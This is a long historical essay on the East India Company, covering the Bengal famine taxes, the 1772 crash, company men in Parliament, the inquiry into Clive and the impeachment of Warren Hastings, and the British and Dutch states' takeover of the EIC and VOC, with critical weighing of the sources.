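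The evidence about the taxes is better. Hastings told the directors in November 1772 that net revenue in 1771 was higher than in 1768, before the famine. He explained that officials had kept it "violently" at its former level. One method was to make surviving villagers pay the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled. W. W. Hunter, a British official who studied the district records in the 1860s, found that the company remitted less than 5 per cent of the land tax in the worst year and then raised it by 10 per cent for the next.

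Gidney writes that the company maintained its tax collection to sustain a high share price. The claim about tax collection is well founded, but the motive is harder to show. The officials who collected the taxes in 1770 were in Bengal, and a reply from the directors to a report of the famine would have taken at least about ten months. The officials had an army to pay and cargoes to buy, and they knew the directors judged them on revenue, so they needed no instruction to put it first.

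Historians mostly agree that drought caused the harvests to fail, but disagree about how much the company worsened the famine. Dalrymple blames several years of plunder for leaving Bengal vulnerable, and contrasts the company's conduct with the relief that Indian rulers commonly organised. Datta gives more weight to the weather and the grain market. UCHRI's *The Total History of the Bengal Famine of 1769-70* describes research that also considers changes in the rivers and forests. Even on the lowest estimate of the deaths, the company is responsible for its tax policy, which took money from people when they most needed it to buy food. The division of powers made matters worse, because the company held the revenue but could treat relief as the nawab's concern. In 1772 the company ended this arrangement and openly took over revenue collection.

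### The crash of 1772

The diwani had raised expectations in London that the company could not meet. Its shareholders increased the dividend from 6 per cent in 1766 to 12.5 per cent by 1771, which doubled the annual cost to about £400,000 on a capital of £3.2 million. From 1767 the company also paid the British government £400,000 a year. Both payments depended on a large and steady surplus from Bengal, but the Mysore war and a growing army were using it up.

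The company also had trouble selling its goods. Tea from China was one of its most valuable imports, but smugglers supplied the American colonies with cheaper Dutch tea. By 1772 roughly 17 million pounds of tea lay unsold in its London warehouses.

Bills of exchange made the company's shortage of cash acute. An employee who had made a fortune in Bengal could pay his rupees into the company's treasury at Calcutta and receive a bill, a written order for the company to pay him in London. The council at Calcutta used the money to pay for soldiers and cargoes, and the directors learned how much they owed only when the ships arrived. The Committee of Secrecy's *Eighth Report* (1773) compared the bills that the settlements drew in 1770 with the directors' orders. The settlements had drawn more than £1 million, but the company paid out only £302,539 on bills in the year to March 1772, so most of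 the payments were still to come.

In June 1772 the banker Alexander Fordyce fled London after losing heavily on East India stock, and credit collapsed across Britain and beyond. The Bengal famine had weakened the company, whose shares many overextended banks held or traded. But those banks would have been in danger anyway, so UCHRI's account goes too far in saying that the famine led to the crisis. In July the directors asked the Bank of England for £400,000 and two weeks later for another £300,000. The bank lent them only £200,000. By August they were asking the government for at least £1 million, and Parliament rescued the company the following year.

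### Did the company claim to rule in its own right?

By 1769 Clive was telling Parliament that the company's members were "sovereigns of a rich, populous, fruitful country". Swati Srivastava's *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* argues that the directors in London came to share his view. In her account, the company first held its sovereign powers as a privilege from the Crown and Parliament, but claimed them as its own right after the conquest of Bengal.

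Her evidence is the minutes of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. According to the online appendix, she photographed the minutes up to 1780 at the British Library and took the rest from a commercial digital collection. Software could not read the handwriting, so she skimmed most of the minutes, sometimes using the clerks' indexes, and read in full those of 600 special shareholder meetings on matters other than elections. In these she noticed that the company usually spoke of its "rights" when it discussed its authority. She then searched the directors' minutes for the same language and counted the matching agenda items for each year from 1750 to 1775. Besides the jumps in 1753 and 1765, the count rose during negotiations with the Dutch and was highest in 1773, when Parliament was imposing new regulation.

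The wording of the petitions changed as well. In 1698, when Parliament was considering a rival company, the directors defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances". In 1772 they wrote only of "sacred rights". A privilege is something a ruler grants, so the directors may have dropped the word because they no longer saw their rights that way.

The counts are weak evidence. "Rights" was also the ordinary word for what anyone held under a contract, lease or charter, so a company that believed all its powers came from Parliament would have used it just as often while Parliament was threatening those powers. The peaks fall in years of bargaining, when lawyers were drafting petitions and treaties. The minutes record decisions rather than debates, and the yearly graph starts in 1750, so it can't show how often the directors of the 1690s used the same language.

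In 1767 the directors separated the profits of trade from the revenue of Bengal and argued that the British public had no claim to the revenue. This supports Srivastava, although their argument could also have rested on the fact that the Mughal emperor, not a British ruler, had granted them that revenue. But when they protested against the 1773 regulation, they asked for the benefit of "the Law of the Land, and the public faith of the Nation". They were defending their rule in Bengal as a right under English law, which Parliament could change.

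## Nabobs in Parliament and the impeachment of Warren Hastings

Some members of the Parliament that imposed new rules on the East India Company in 1773 had made their fortunes working for the Company. The British called such men nabobs, after the nawabs they had dealt with in India. In 1771 a London magazine, quoted in History Today's *Rehabilitating the East India Company’s Nabobs*, defined a nabob as someone who had "by art, fraud, cruelty, and imposition obtained the fortune of an Asiatic prince". According to Journal of the American Revolution's *The East India Company and Parliament’s “Fateful Decision” of 1767* (2019), two or three hundred officials came home between the 1760s and the 1780s. Most simply lived well, but several bought large estates and seats in the House of Commons.

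Lord Chatham, a former prime minister, complained in 1770 that "importers of foreign gold" had forced their way into Parliament. His own family owed its rise to the fortune of his grandfather, a governor of Madras who sold a famous diamond to the regent of France.

### From Bengal to a seat in the Commons

The company paid its employees small salaries and let them trade for themselves. After Plassey, the largest fortunes came from presents. A Commons committee later found that Bengal's rulers had given company men more than £2 million between 1757 and 1765.

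The directors tried to limit the bills of exchange that EIC officials used to send their private profits home. Officials could instead buy diamonds, or lend their rupees to the Dutch or French company in Bengal and be repaid in Europe. Clive sent much of his first fortune home through the Dutch. The rival companies used these loans to buy their Indian cargoes.

Many parliamentary boroughs had few voters, and the local landowner or the voters would sell the seat. Before the election of 1784, the government's election manager thought 72 seats could be bought. Men with East India connections won 20 of these, according to Philips (1940), in *The East India Company 1784-1834*. Clive, who had sat for Shrewsbury since 1761, wanted a more permanent hold on a seat, so in 1767 he bought estates that gave him control of the borough of Bishop's Castle. His younger brother William sat for it in every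 Parliament from 1780 to 1812. Philips thinks the nabobs had held too much power in India to enjoy a quiet retirement, and the Commons was a route to influence and a baronetcy.

### Votes in the company

Returned officials also wanted votes in the company because its shareholders elected the directors. The directors could sue a former employee over his conduct, stop his income or give his nephew a post in Bengal.

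Until 1773 anyone with at least £500 of stock had one vote, however much he owned. Rich men therefore lent stock to their friends before an election and took it back afterwards, a practice known as splitting. In 1763 Clive spent about £100,000 on stock, enough for 200 votes, to defeat Laurence Sulivan, the most powerful director. Sulivan was threatening the £27,000 a year that Clive drew from the company's lands around Calcutta under a grant from Mir Jafar. Clive lost, but his allies won control the next year, and the company confirmed this income for another ten years.

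These contests also weakened discipline in India. An official who disobeyed an order could hope that his friends would control the board by the time his punishment was due.

In 1773 Parliament raised the amount of East India Company stock needed for a vote to £1,000 and made buyers hold their stock for a year before voting. It also gave more votes to large holders, up to four for £10,000. Large holders could still gain votes by dividing their stock among other people, as Philips points out, because ten people with £1,000 each had ten votes.

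### How many MPs?

Philips counts two groups of MPs. The first, which he calls the Indian interest, consisted of returned officials and their relatives. The second consisted of directors, shipowners and City merchants who had profited from the company's business at home. He leaves out MPs whose only connection to the company was owning its stock.

Bowen argues in *Revenue and Reform* (1991) that most MPs of the 1760s were ill-equipped to deal with India. He finds only nineteen exceptions among the members elected in 1768, seven of them directors. A January 1831 count in The Spectator's *Parliamentary Influence of the East India Company* covers ten directors and 51 "Proprietors and others". The other figures in the table are from Philips.

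| Date | Who is counted | MPs | Share of the Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1768 | Members equipped to deal with India | 19 | 3% |
| 1774 | Returned officials | 13 | 2% |
| 1783 | Returned officials | 18 | 3% |
| 1783 | Both of Philips's groups | 58 | 10% |
| 1784 | Both groups | 60 | 11% |
| 1802 | Both groups | 95 | 14% |
| 1806 | Both groups | 103 | 16% |
| 1831 | Directors, stockholders and others | 61 | 9% |
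| By 1834 | Both groups | 45 | 7% |

The shares assume a House of 558 members before 1801. *A balancing Act?*, a study of parliamentary reform, records that the total was 658 after that, including 100 from Ireland.

Journalists now repeat some larger figures. The news site Common Dreams, citing a New York Times essay by William Dalrymple, reports that about one MP in 20 sat on the company's board, more than a fifth of the directors sat in Parliament at some point, and about 40 per cent of MPs were shareholders.

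The first figure, one MP in 20, cannot be right, because it would mean 28 directors in the House before 1801 and 33 afterwards, and the board had only 24 seats. The seven directors elected in 1768 and the ten sitting in 1831 made up between 1 and 2 per cent of the House. One in 20 is close to the share of returned officials and their relatives, who held 31 seats in 1783, so someone may have confused the two groups. The claim about the share of directors who were MPs is plausible and may even be low, since about thirty men took turns on the board and ten of them were MPs in 1831 alone.

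The 40 per cent figure is too high for the years Philips studied, 1784 to 1834. He says that between 60 and 100 MPs usually had no link to the company except their stock. Even if every member of his two groups owned stock, the groups at their largest would total about 203 MPs, less than a third of the House, whereas 40 per cent would have been 263. The figure could be true of the 1760s, when speculation in the company's stock was at its height, but Common Dreams gives no date for it.

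### Did they vote together?

In November 1783 Charles James Fox, a leading minister, introduced a bill to put the East India Company under commissioners named by Parliament. Of the 58 MPs with East India connections, 41 had been supporting Fox's government. Twelve of them deserted it over the bill, but at least half of the 58 still backed the bill, though most of the company's directors opposed it. After the 1784 election, 36 of the 60 MPs with such connections supported the new prime minister, William Pitt the Younger, and 14 supported Fox.

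Philips concludes that these MPs "seldom co-operated" except on Indian business, and often disagreed even about that. Directors and shipowners wanted to protect the company's monopoly, while some returned officials wanted to open the trade. The Spectator warned in 1831 that an East India connection was only one of an MP's interests and might not outweigh the others.

A smaller group with a common financial claim may have been more effective. Muhammad Ali, the nawab the EIC had supported in the Carnatic, had borrowed huge sums from company servants at high interest and given them claims on his land revenue. Fourteen people connected with these debts won seats between April and July 1784, eleven of them as supporters of Pitt. Pitt's India Act of that year ordered an inquiry into whether the debts were genuine, and the directors wanted to pay only those that were. In October, Pitt's new board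 for Indian affairs overruled the directors and accepted every debt as just.

Edmund Burke, an Irish-born MP and an ally of Fox, accused Pitt of paying for election support. Philips thinks the board's decision strengthens the case that there was such a bargain, and it is hard to see why else the government would skip an inquiry it had just required by law.

Philips also finds that the directors had the most success against ministers between 1802 and 1806, when the company had the most friends in the Commons, and the least in the early 1830s, when it had the fewest. This evidence is suggestive, but it is only one rise and one fall over fifty years in which much else changed.

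### The inquiry into Clive

General John Burgoyne, MP for Preston, chaired a committee that began investigating the company's servants in 1772. In May 1773 he asked the Commons to agree to three resolutions:

1. Whatever British subjects won by force or by treaty with foreign princes belonged to the state.
2. It was illegal for people entrusted with public power to keep such gains for themselves.
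3. People in Bengal had used their powers to acquire very large sums and had kept them.

The Commons agreed to all three. Burgoyne then turned to Clive, who had to defend himself on three successive days, according to UK Parliament's *The East India Company and public opinion*.

Clive told the committee that he had walked through the treasury at Murshidabad, Bengal's capital, between heaps of gold and jewels, and that when he remembered it he was astonished at his "own moderation". He later argued that no law or company rule had forbidden presents in 1757, that Mir Jafar had given the money freely, and that the directors had known about it and thanked him for his services.

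On 21 May Burgoyne moved that Clive had used his position to obtain £234,000 and had abused his powers in doing so. The House voted 155 to 95 to remove the words about his position. It agreed that he had received the money but refused to call this an abuse. Alexander Wedderburn, the solicitor-general, who had received his seat at Bishop's Castle from Clive, then moved that Clive had rendered "great and meritorious services to this country", and nobody voted against the motion.

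*Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* says Parliament cleared Clive of all charges. This is roughly true, but Parliament's finding about the money he received stood. The *Journal of the American Revolution* gives a lower sum, £160,000, for his reward after Plassey, probably because it counts Mir Jafar's personal gift but not Clive's shares as commander and committee member.

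The House had declared a practice illegal and then excused Clive, who had gained most from it. Its leniency was defensible, since the resolutions were new and he had taken the money sixteen years earlier, but Company money had also bought him friends. He died in November 1774, probably by suicide.

### How the Commons came to impeach Hastings

Parliament named Warren Hastings the first governor-general in 1773. By then it had forbidden company officials to accept presents and claimed a right to supervise the company. In 1782 it called on the directors to remove him, mainly for imprisoning the raja of Benares. They agreed in August, but the shareholders objected by a large majority. In October the directors withdrew the recall, explaining that it would be improper to weaken his authority during a war.

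Hastings resigned and reached England in June 1785, and the directors unanimously thanked him. Edmund Burke, who had defended the company's charter in the 1760s, prepared to prosecute him. Burke got much of his information from Philip Francis, a former member of Hastings's council whom Hastings had wounded in a duel.

In an impeachment, the House of Commons prosecutes and the House of Lords judges. The Commons votes on each charge, or article, and appoints some of its members as managers to present the case. After hearing the evidence, the peers vote on each charge, and a simple majority decides. The offences are "high crimes and misdemeanours", which need not break any particular statute. The king cannot stop the trial with a pardon. The procedure suited Burke because an ordinary criminal court was badly equipped to judge his accusation that Hastings had misused power on another continent.

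In June 1786 the Commons rejected the first charge, that Hastings had hired out company troops for a war of conquest against the Rohillas, neighbours of Awadh. Twelve days later it accepted the charge about Benares by 119 votes to 79, because Pitt unexpectedly supported it. The Commons voted on the other charges in 1787, and that May Burke formally accused Hastings before the Lords.

### The main charges

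The ruler of Awadh ceded his rights over Benares to the company in 1775. The raja of Benares, Chait Singh, paid the company about 2.3 million rupees a year. When war with France began in 1778, Hastings demanded another 500,000 rupees a year and later some cavalry. The raja was slow to comply, so Hastings decided to fine him 5 million rupees. In 1781 Hastings went to Benares with a small escort and arrested the raja. The raja's followers killed the guards, Hastings fled, and the company's army had to retake the city. Hastings gave Benares to the raja's nephew, who had to pay 4 million rupees a year. Pitt thought that Hastings had a right to ask for help in wartime but that the fine was out of all proportion to the offence.

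The second charge concerned the Begums of Awadh, the mother and grandmother of its nawab. The nawab, who owed the company a great deal of money, claimed their lands and treasure, but the company had guaranteed the mother's property. Hastings withdrew the guarantee, alleging that the Begums had helped Chait Singh's rebels. In January 1782 troops occupied their palace at Faizabad. Their two chief stewards spent months in irons, until the household handed over more than 5 million rupees towards the nawab's debt. Much of Hastings's evidence of rebellion consisted of sworn statements that his friends collected after he had decided to act.

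The charges about presents relied on the 1773 ban on accepting them. In 1781 Hastings accepted 1 million rupees, about £100,000, from the nawab of Awadh. He spent it on the company's army, told the directors months later, and asked to keep an equal sum for himself. The request did him more harm than the present because it made a public expense look private.

The managers also accused Hastings of buying support with contracts. He had given Stephen Sulivan the contract to supply the company's opium without inviting other bids, and Sulivan sold the contract on at a large profit. Sulivan's father Laurence, Clive's old enemy, led the Hastings party among the directors. Philips notes that Laurence also owed Hastings £7,000. These ties show how an official in Calcutta could reward the men in London who were supposed to judge him, though they do not prove a bribe.

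### Burke's theory of trust

Burke had set out the theory behind the prosecution in 1783, when he told the Commons that it was "of the very essence of every trust to be rendered accountable". He developed it in a four-day opening speech to the Lords. He argued that anyone with power over others holds it in trust for their benefit, and so must answer to whoever granted it. The company held British powers under its charter and acts of Parliament, which made it sovereign over Indians but subordinate to Britain. Hastings got his powers from the company, so he too had to answer to Parliament.

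Burke added that nobody could have given Hastings absolute power, because the king and Parliament did not have it themselves and people cannot give what they do not have. He used this principle to limit what a company could do in a state's name. Grotius had earlier used it to show that individuals had a right to punish before there were states.

*Corporate Sovereign Awakening* quotes Hastings's reply from Burke's speech. Hastings said that the ruler of Awadh had ceded sovereignty over Benares to the company, and that any rights that came with it must rest on "the law, custom, and usage of the Mogul empire" and not on an act of Parliament. He argued that this custom allowed a ruler to demand help from a subordinate landholder in wartime and punish him for refusing.

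Hastings also pleaded necessity. The company was fighting the Marathas, Mysore and the French at once, and in March 1783 he had written angrily to the directors about their failure to pay for these wars. They later commended him for finding the money.

Hastings was right that much of the company's authority in India had an Indian source, since the emperor, not Parliament, had granted the diwani. But no Mughal court could by then try a governor-general, so if only Mughal law governed his conduct, nobody could enforce it. Burke also disputed Hastings's account of that law, saying that Mughal emperors had never given their officers unlimited power and that the law of nations was the same in Asia as in Europe. Hastings's friends had written parts of his defence in a hurry, and his lawyers later disowned its more extreme claims.

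Burke said that the company, as a trustee, had taken on duties to Indians when it accepted the diwani. But only British politicians could enforce these duties, and some of those politicians had made their money in India. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue a trustee who cheats them, whereas Chait Singh and the Begums could not start an impeachment.

### Seven years in Westminster Hall

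The trial opened in February 1788 and was at first so fashionable that tickets sold for as much as £50. It lasted until April 1795, although the court sat for fewer than 150 days. The Lords heard the case only during sessions of Parliament, when other business allowed. They insisted on the ordinary rules of evidence, which excluded much of what the managers had collected. They also made the prosecution finish every charge before the defence began. In 1791 the managers dropped most of the articles and kept those on Benares, the Begums, presents and contracts.

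The long delay helped Hastings. Fox and Burke, the leading managers, quarrelled over the French Revolution, and the public lost interest. Thomas Macaulay wrote in his 1841 essay on Hastings that about 160 peers walked in the opening procession and that sixty of them had died by the end of the trial.

Only 29 peers voted on the verdict. They acquitted Hastings on the Benares and Begums charges by 23 votes to 6. According to Macaulay, the majorities on the other charges were larger, and some acquittals were unanimous.

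Burke had expected to lose, and blamed corruption and the company's friends in Parliament. The company certainly had friends there, but the verdict can be explained without them. Most peers stayed away, many because they had not heard enough of the evidence to judge, and those who voted had heard years of it under rules that favoured the defence.

### What the trial changed

P. J. Marshall examined the charges one by one in *The Impeachment of Warren Hastings* (1965), which is still the standard study. He found more substance in some of them than Hastings's admirers had admitted, but not the systematic criminality that Burke described. On this view, the impeachment failed largely because Burke overstated his case and tried to prove it in an unsuitable court.

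Dalrymple thinks the trial succeeded in another way. According to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening*, he argues that it publicised the company's violence and corruption, established that the company had to answer to Parliament and prepared the way for closer control. The timing counts against part of this argument, because Parliament passed its two main acts for supervising the company in 1773 and 1784, before the trial began. Philips finds that British interest in India declined after war with France broke out in 1793, and that from 1807 the Commons no longer debated even the annual Indian budget.

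The trial was also a weak precedent. Lord Wellesley, who became governor-general three years after the verdict, conquered far more territory than Hastings had. James Paull, a merchant who had traded in Awadh, entered the Commons in 1805 and tried to have Wellesley impeached, but the House rejected the charges in 1808. The prospect of a seven-year trial may still have deterred later governors-general, though this would leave few traces in the records.

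Nicholas Dirks argues in *The Scandal of Empire* (2006) that Burke turned a scandal about conquest into one about a single man's conduct, and so made the empire respectable. Burke demanded that Britain govern India justly and did not ask it to leave. If British rule was a trust, it could continue under better trustees. This interpretation describes the effect of Burke's argument well but is less convincing as an account of his purpose, since he spent more than ten years on the cause, became unpopular for it and lost.

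Impeachment punishes individuals, and the articles named only Hastings, though Burke sometimes spoke as if the company were on trial. He compared it to an army that pillaged people under the pretence of commerce. The company took almost no public part in the proceedings. Its directors' minutes do not mention the Commons vote of 1786, it hired no lawyers until the trial began, and it never petitioned Parliament about the case. After the acquittal it granted Hastings £4,000 a year and lent him £50,000 without interest to help pay his legal costs.

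If convicted, Hastings could have lost his fortune and his freedom. The company would still have kept Benares and the extra revenue he had imposed there, and the proceedings did not oblige it to repay the Begums.

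## How the British and Dutch states took over the East India Companies, 1767-1874

Parliament took away the EIC's powers through laws passed between 1767 and 1858, usually when the company needed money or its charter came up for renewal. The trial of Warren Hastings did not change those powers. The Dutch state took over the VOC much faster, after a war with Britain left the company unable to pay its debts.

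### A share of Bengal's revenue, 1767

The diwani of 1765 made the EIC look immensely rich, and its shareholders and the government both wanted some of the money. The Commons began an inquiry in November 1766. Lord Chatham, the prime minister, held that Bengal belonged to the Crown.

The government and the company made a bargain that left this question open. The company agreed to pay the state £400,000 a year for two years from February 1767, and in return it kept its Indian territory and revenue for that period. Parliament also overruled the shareholders, who had just voted themselves a 12.5 per cent dividend, and limited the dividend to 10 per cent.

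The company did gain direct recognition of its territorial acquisitions from Parliament, apparently for the first time, according to Ilbert's *Government of India*. But although the emperor had granted the diwani forever, Parliament treated it as a lease, recognising the acquisitions for only two years and then, under a new agreement in 1769, for another five.

### The price of a loan, 1773

In July 1772 the directors admitted that they were £1,293,000 short of what they had to pay over the next three months. Parliament lent the company £1.4 million at 4 per cent and suspended its annual £400,000 payment to the state until it repaid the loan. (*Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* puts the loan at £1.5 million.) In exchange, the company had to cut its dividend to 6 per cent, show its accounts to the Treasury twice a year, and accept no more than £300,000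 a year in bills of exchange from India. These bills had worsened its shortage of cash.

The directors protested that they would rather refuse the loan than accept the government's terms for ruling Bengal. But they had nowhere else to borrow, and the Regulating Act passed by a large majority. It put a governor-general and four councillors in charge of Bengal. Parliament chose the first five, and for five years only the king could remove them, at the directors' request. Madras and Bombay needed the Bengal government's consent to start a war, except in an emergency. The Crown also appointed judges to a new supreme court at Calcutta.

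The English charters had long left the Crown dependent on whatever the company chose to reveal. Parliament also began to correct this by requiring the directors to send ministers copies of everything about revenue, government and war within fourteen days of receiving letters from Bengal. The company still had its monopoly, army and territory, and would choose the governor-general again after the five years.

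The Act worked badly. Hastings, the governor-general, had only one of the council's five votes, and three councillors sent from England regularly outvoted him until one of them died. Parliament had also not made clear whether the council or the court was supreme. When the sheriff's officers tried to serve the court's writ on a Bengal landowner, the council sent sepoys to drive them away. Parliament settled the matter largely in the council's favour in 1781.

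### Fox's bill and Pitt's Act, 1783-1784

By then two parliamentary committees were publishing hostile reports on how the company governed. The shareholders made matters worse in 1782 by keeping Hastings in office against the wishes of both the Commons and their own directors.

Charles James Fox proposed a bill to replace the directors with seven commissioners, named in the bill, who would govern the company's territories and could appoint or dismiss anyone in its service. Nine assistants, chosen from the largest shareholders, would manage the trade. For four years, the king could remove the commissioners only if one of the Houses of Parliament asked him to. Fox's opponents objected that he was giving every job in India to his political friends. The bill passed the Commons easily, but George III used his influence to defeat it in the Lords and then dismissed the government.

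His successor, William Pitt the Younger, avoided the question of jobs. His India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control of two ministers and four other privy councillors. They were unpaid and appointed nobody in India, but they could read all the company's papers and rewrite any dispatch about government, war or revenue. If the directors delayed, the Board could send its own orders. It could also send secret orders through a committee of three directors, who were not to tell the others. Shareholders could no longer reverse a decision the Board had approved.

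The directors still ran the trade and made most of the appointments, though the Crown could recall anyone they sent to India. Pitt gained control of policy but left the directors this valuable patronage, which probably explains why the company accepted his Act after fighting Fox's bill so hard.

The directors had little power to refuse the Board. In 1788 the Board sent four royal regiments to India and charged their cost to Indian revenue. The directors objected that they had not asked for troops and should not have to pay for them. Parliament sided with the Board but limited how many soldiers the Board could charge to India.

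### Why conquest continued

In the 1784 Act, Parliament declared that "schemes of conquest and extension of dominion" were against the wish, honour and policy of the nation. It forbade the governor-general to start a war, or make an alliance for one, without express authority from London, but fifty years later the company ruled far more of India.

The prohibition had wide exceptions. A governor-general could fight without permission if an Indian ruler had attacked the British or was preparing to do so. The same applied if the ruler threatened a state that depended on the company or whose territory it had guaranteed by treaty. The governor-general judged whether preparations had begun, and London could not question his judgement for months. Each new guarantee also gave him another frontier to defend. The clause did not require the company to return land it won in a permitted war. In 1789 Tipu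 Sultan of Mysore attacked Travancore, a British ally, and under the peace of 1792 he lost half his kingdom.

London could also authorise an offensive war, so the Act restrained the governor-general more than it restrained ministers. Lord Wellesley annexed territory throughout his seven years in office, and the company kept that territory although the cost put the company back in financial difficulty.

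More territory did not reliably bring in more money. In accounts reproduced by British History Online, India had a surplus of about £3.1 million in 1822-23, before deducting the company's charges in England. Three years later, during a war with Burma, it had a deficit of about £3 million. The company gained Assam and two stretches of the Burmese coast from the war.

### Every twenty years

Parliament granted the British East India Company exclusive trading rights for a fixed term. The rights continued after that term unless Parliament gave three years' notice and repaid what the state owed the company. Parliament could give that notice as the end of a term approached, so the directors had to bargain for a renewal. Ministers could hold an inquiry first and then set their conditions. They had the same advantage, at less convenient times, when the company asked for loans. *From Ledger to Budget*,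 a study of the company's accounts, attributes ministers' deep involvement in its finances after 1767 to Parliament's powers over taxation and company charters.

Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that in April 1811 the Chancellor of the Exchequer moved to give notice that the state would repay the East India Company £1,207,559 on 10 April 1814. He was opening negotiations with the company rather than trying to close it.

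In 1793 the company easily renewed its charter for another twenty years, with few changes. Britain had just gone to war with France, Indian finances looked healthy, and Pitt's friend Henry Dundas ran the Board of Control.

In 1813 the British company was in a much weaker position. Wellesley's wars had forced it to ask Parliament for help again, and a Commons committee had been investigating it since 1808. Napoleon had closed the ports of Europe, so British merchants demanded access to Asian ports. The directors argued that they needed the monopoly's profits to govern India, but they had kept their accounts so badly that nobody could tell whether the Indian trade made a profit. Parliament opened the Indian trade to other British merchants and left the company its monopoly of tea and of trade with China. The company continued to govern India for another twenty years, but "without prejudice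 to the undoubted sovereignty of the Crown". From then on, it had to keep separate commercial and territorial accounts.

Parliament took away the company's remaining monopoly in 1833 and told it to stop trading. The Whigs, who favoured free trade, were in power, and the company had fewer friends in the Commons than at any time since the 1780s. It went on governing India for another twenty years, though it now held the territory "in trust for His Majesty". Although it no longer traded, the company was still useful because its directors had experience of India and the Board could overrule them.

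The last renewal, in 1853, set no new term and let the company govern until Parliament decided otherwise. Parliament cut the number of directors from twenty-four to eighteen and let the Crown choose six of them. It also opened the civil service to competitive examination, so the directors lost the patronage that Pitt had deliberately left them.

### Rebellion and Crown rule, 1857-1858

In May 1857 Indian soldiers of the company's Bengal army mutinied, and the rebellion spread across much of northern India. Because the Act of 1853 had dropped the old twenty-year terms, which would have given the company a right to govern until the 1870s, ministers could end its rule as soon as they had the votes in Parliament.

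The philosopher John Stuart Mill, who worked for the company, wrote its defence. The company had a fair complaint. Ministers had been able to overrule its directors on every question of government since 1784, so the rebellion was at least as much a failure of the Board as of the company.

Parliament needed three attempts to agree on a replacement for Company rule. Lord Palmerston's government fell before it could pass the first bill. Benjamin Disraeli's bill would have let the citizens of Manchester and other large towns elect some members of a council for India, and it was so widely mocked that nobody would defend it. Parliament passed the third bill, *An Act for the better Government of India*, in August 1858. It declared that India would be governed ["by and in the Name of Her Majesty"].

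A Secretary of State took over the powers and staff of the directors and the Board. The company's directors elected seven of the first fifteen members of his council. The Crown took over the company's army, but many of its European soldiers refused to transfer without a new enlistment bonus, and the government offered them their discharge instead.

### Who paid the shareholders

The shareholders benefited financially from losing their powers. The table, based on Ilbert's account of the Acts, shows the dividends Parliament allowed them and what the state claimed for itself.

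| Year | Dividend | The state's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1767 | Up to 10%, later 12.5% | £400,000 a year |
| 1773 | Up to 6% until the company repaid its loan, then 7% until it reduced its other debts | Annual payment suspended |
| 1781 | Up to 8% | £400,000 once, then three-quarters of the remaining profit |
| 1793 | Up to 10% | £500,000 a year out of any surplus |
| 1813 | 10.5% | Five-sixths of any surplus |
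| 1833 | 10.5%, guaranteed | All the revenue, held in trust for the Crown |

The state's claims were often worth little. The company couldn't meet the payments that Parliament set in 1781, and the surplus promised in 1793 never appeared.

Until 1833 the dividend depended at least partly on the company's business, but after that Indian taxpayers guaranteed it. The company's stock had a face value of £6 million, so the 10.5 per cent dividend came to £630,000 a year. Some shareholders objected at a meeting in 1833 to making this a burden on the people of India, but they lost the vote.

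Parliament could buy out the British East India Company's shareholders by paying £200 for every £100 of stock. To cover this, the company paid £2 million into a security fund that was supposed to grow to £12 million, which would have taken about forty years at 4.6 per cent. When Britain took possession of India in 1858, Parliament kept the dividend as a charge on Indian revenue and added the company's debts to it.

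For its last sixteen years the company did little except manage its shareholders' dividend. In 1873 Parliament arranged to end the dividend too. The shareholders complained that the government wanted the security fund too soon, and a minister told the Commons that he had largely met their main objection, according to Hansard. Under UK Parliament's *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873*, the last dividend covered the period to 30 April 1874, and the company was dissolved that year. A shareholder who had held £100 of stock since 1834 had received about £420 in dividends and was entitled to another £200.

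### The bankruptcy of the VOC

The VOC's charter had expiry dates too, but Dutch politicians used renewals more to get favours from the company than to control it. During wars the States General sometimes asked for money or warships in return for a renewal. Towns asked for seats on the board, and Haarlem and Leiden each got one in the 1642 renewal. Nationaal Archief's *Introduction to the Archives of the Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie* dates the first real doubts about the company's methods to the late eighteenth century. The politicians best placed to question the company had good reasons not to, because city governments chose the directors and had close ties to them.

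The Dutch East India Company's business in Asia lost money every year of the eighteenth century, partly because of rising administrative costs. Profits from auctions in the Netherlands covered the losses. When the Fourth Anglo-Dutch War began in 1780, the fleets stopped coming home and the company had almost nothing to sell. It lost its credit at once and needed the state's help to survive.

In 1786 the province of Holland added six directors to the Amsterdam board to supervise Asian affairs. They belonged to the reforming side of a bitter political quarrel, and Zeeland did not accept the new department until 1790. Holland also gave the company 21 million guilders in 1788, far less than it needed. By 1790 its debts in the Netherlands had reached 91.1 million guilders, and it had lost 11.3 million there in a single year, according to *The Activities of S.C. Nederburgh as Commissioner-General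 (1791–1799)* (2010).

French troops overran the Dutch Republic in 1795, and the Batavian Republic replaced it. The new state dismissed the Dutch East India Company's directors from 1 March 1796 and put a committee of twenty-one in charge. The charter lapsed on 31 December 1799, and the state took the company's possessions, as *The East Indies* records.

The Dutch state also took over the company's debts. Reynders writes that these eventually reached 219 million guilders and troubled the Dutch government well into the nineteenth century. That total is more than double the figure for 1790, but ten more years of similar losses would account for most of the increase. After the Napoleonic Wars, the Dutch government ruled the company's former territories directly.

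### Explaining the takeovers

Phillips and Sharman give two main reasons for the decline of company-states. Wars and large territories became too expensive for a business that had to make a profit. Meanwhile, European states built professional administrations and learned to govern distant places themselves, so they no longer needed companies to do it.

The first reason, financial trouble, applies to both companies. The VOC's costs in Asia exceeded its income there for a century, and the EIC had to ask Parliament for help within eight years of receiving the diwani. But financial trouble does not explain the final step in Britain in 1858. By then the EIC had not traded for a generation, and its shareholders' income no longer depended on how well it governed.

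The growing strength of states helps explain the British case. Parliament could lend the EIC more than a million pounds in 1773 and send regiments to India in 1788. But it was slow to use this new capacity, and let the company administer India for another seventy years. State strength does not explain the Dutch case. The Batavian Republic was a weak state that had just lost a war, and it took over the VOC because the company was bankrupt and nobody else would pay its debts.

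Ideas about companies were changing too. In 1772 William Bolts, who had a grievance because the company had expelled him from Bengal, called it ridiculous to give "a body of mere traders" unlimited sovereign authority. According to a review in the history journal Connections, Phillips and Sharman's book *Outsourcing Empire* links the EIC's fall to a new British economics that separated public power from private business. Parliament required separate accounts for the two in 1813 and separated them completely in 1833. But merchants who wanted the India trade for themselves had an obvious reason to favor the new theory. In their article, Phillips and Sharman are more cautious about the role of ideas. They argue that company-states ended because they had become unworkable, rather than because people could no longer conceive of them.

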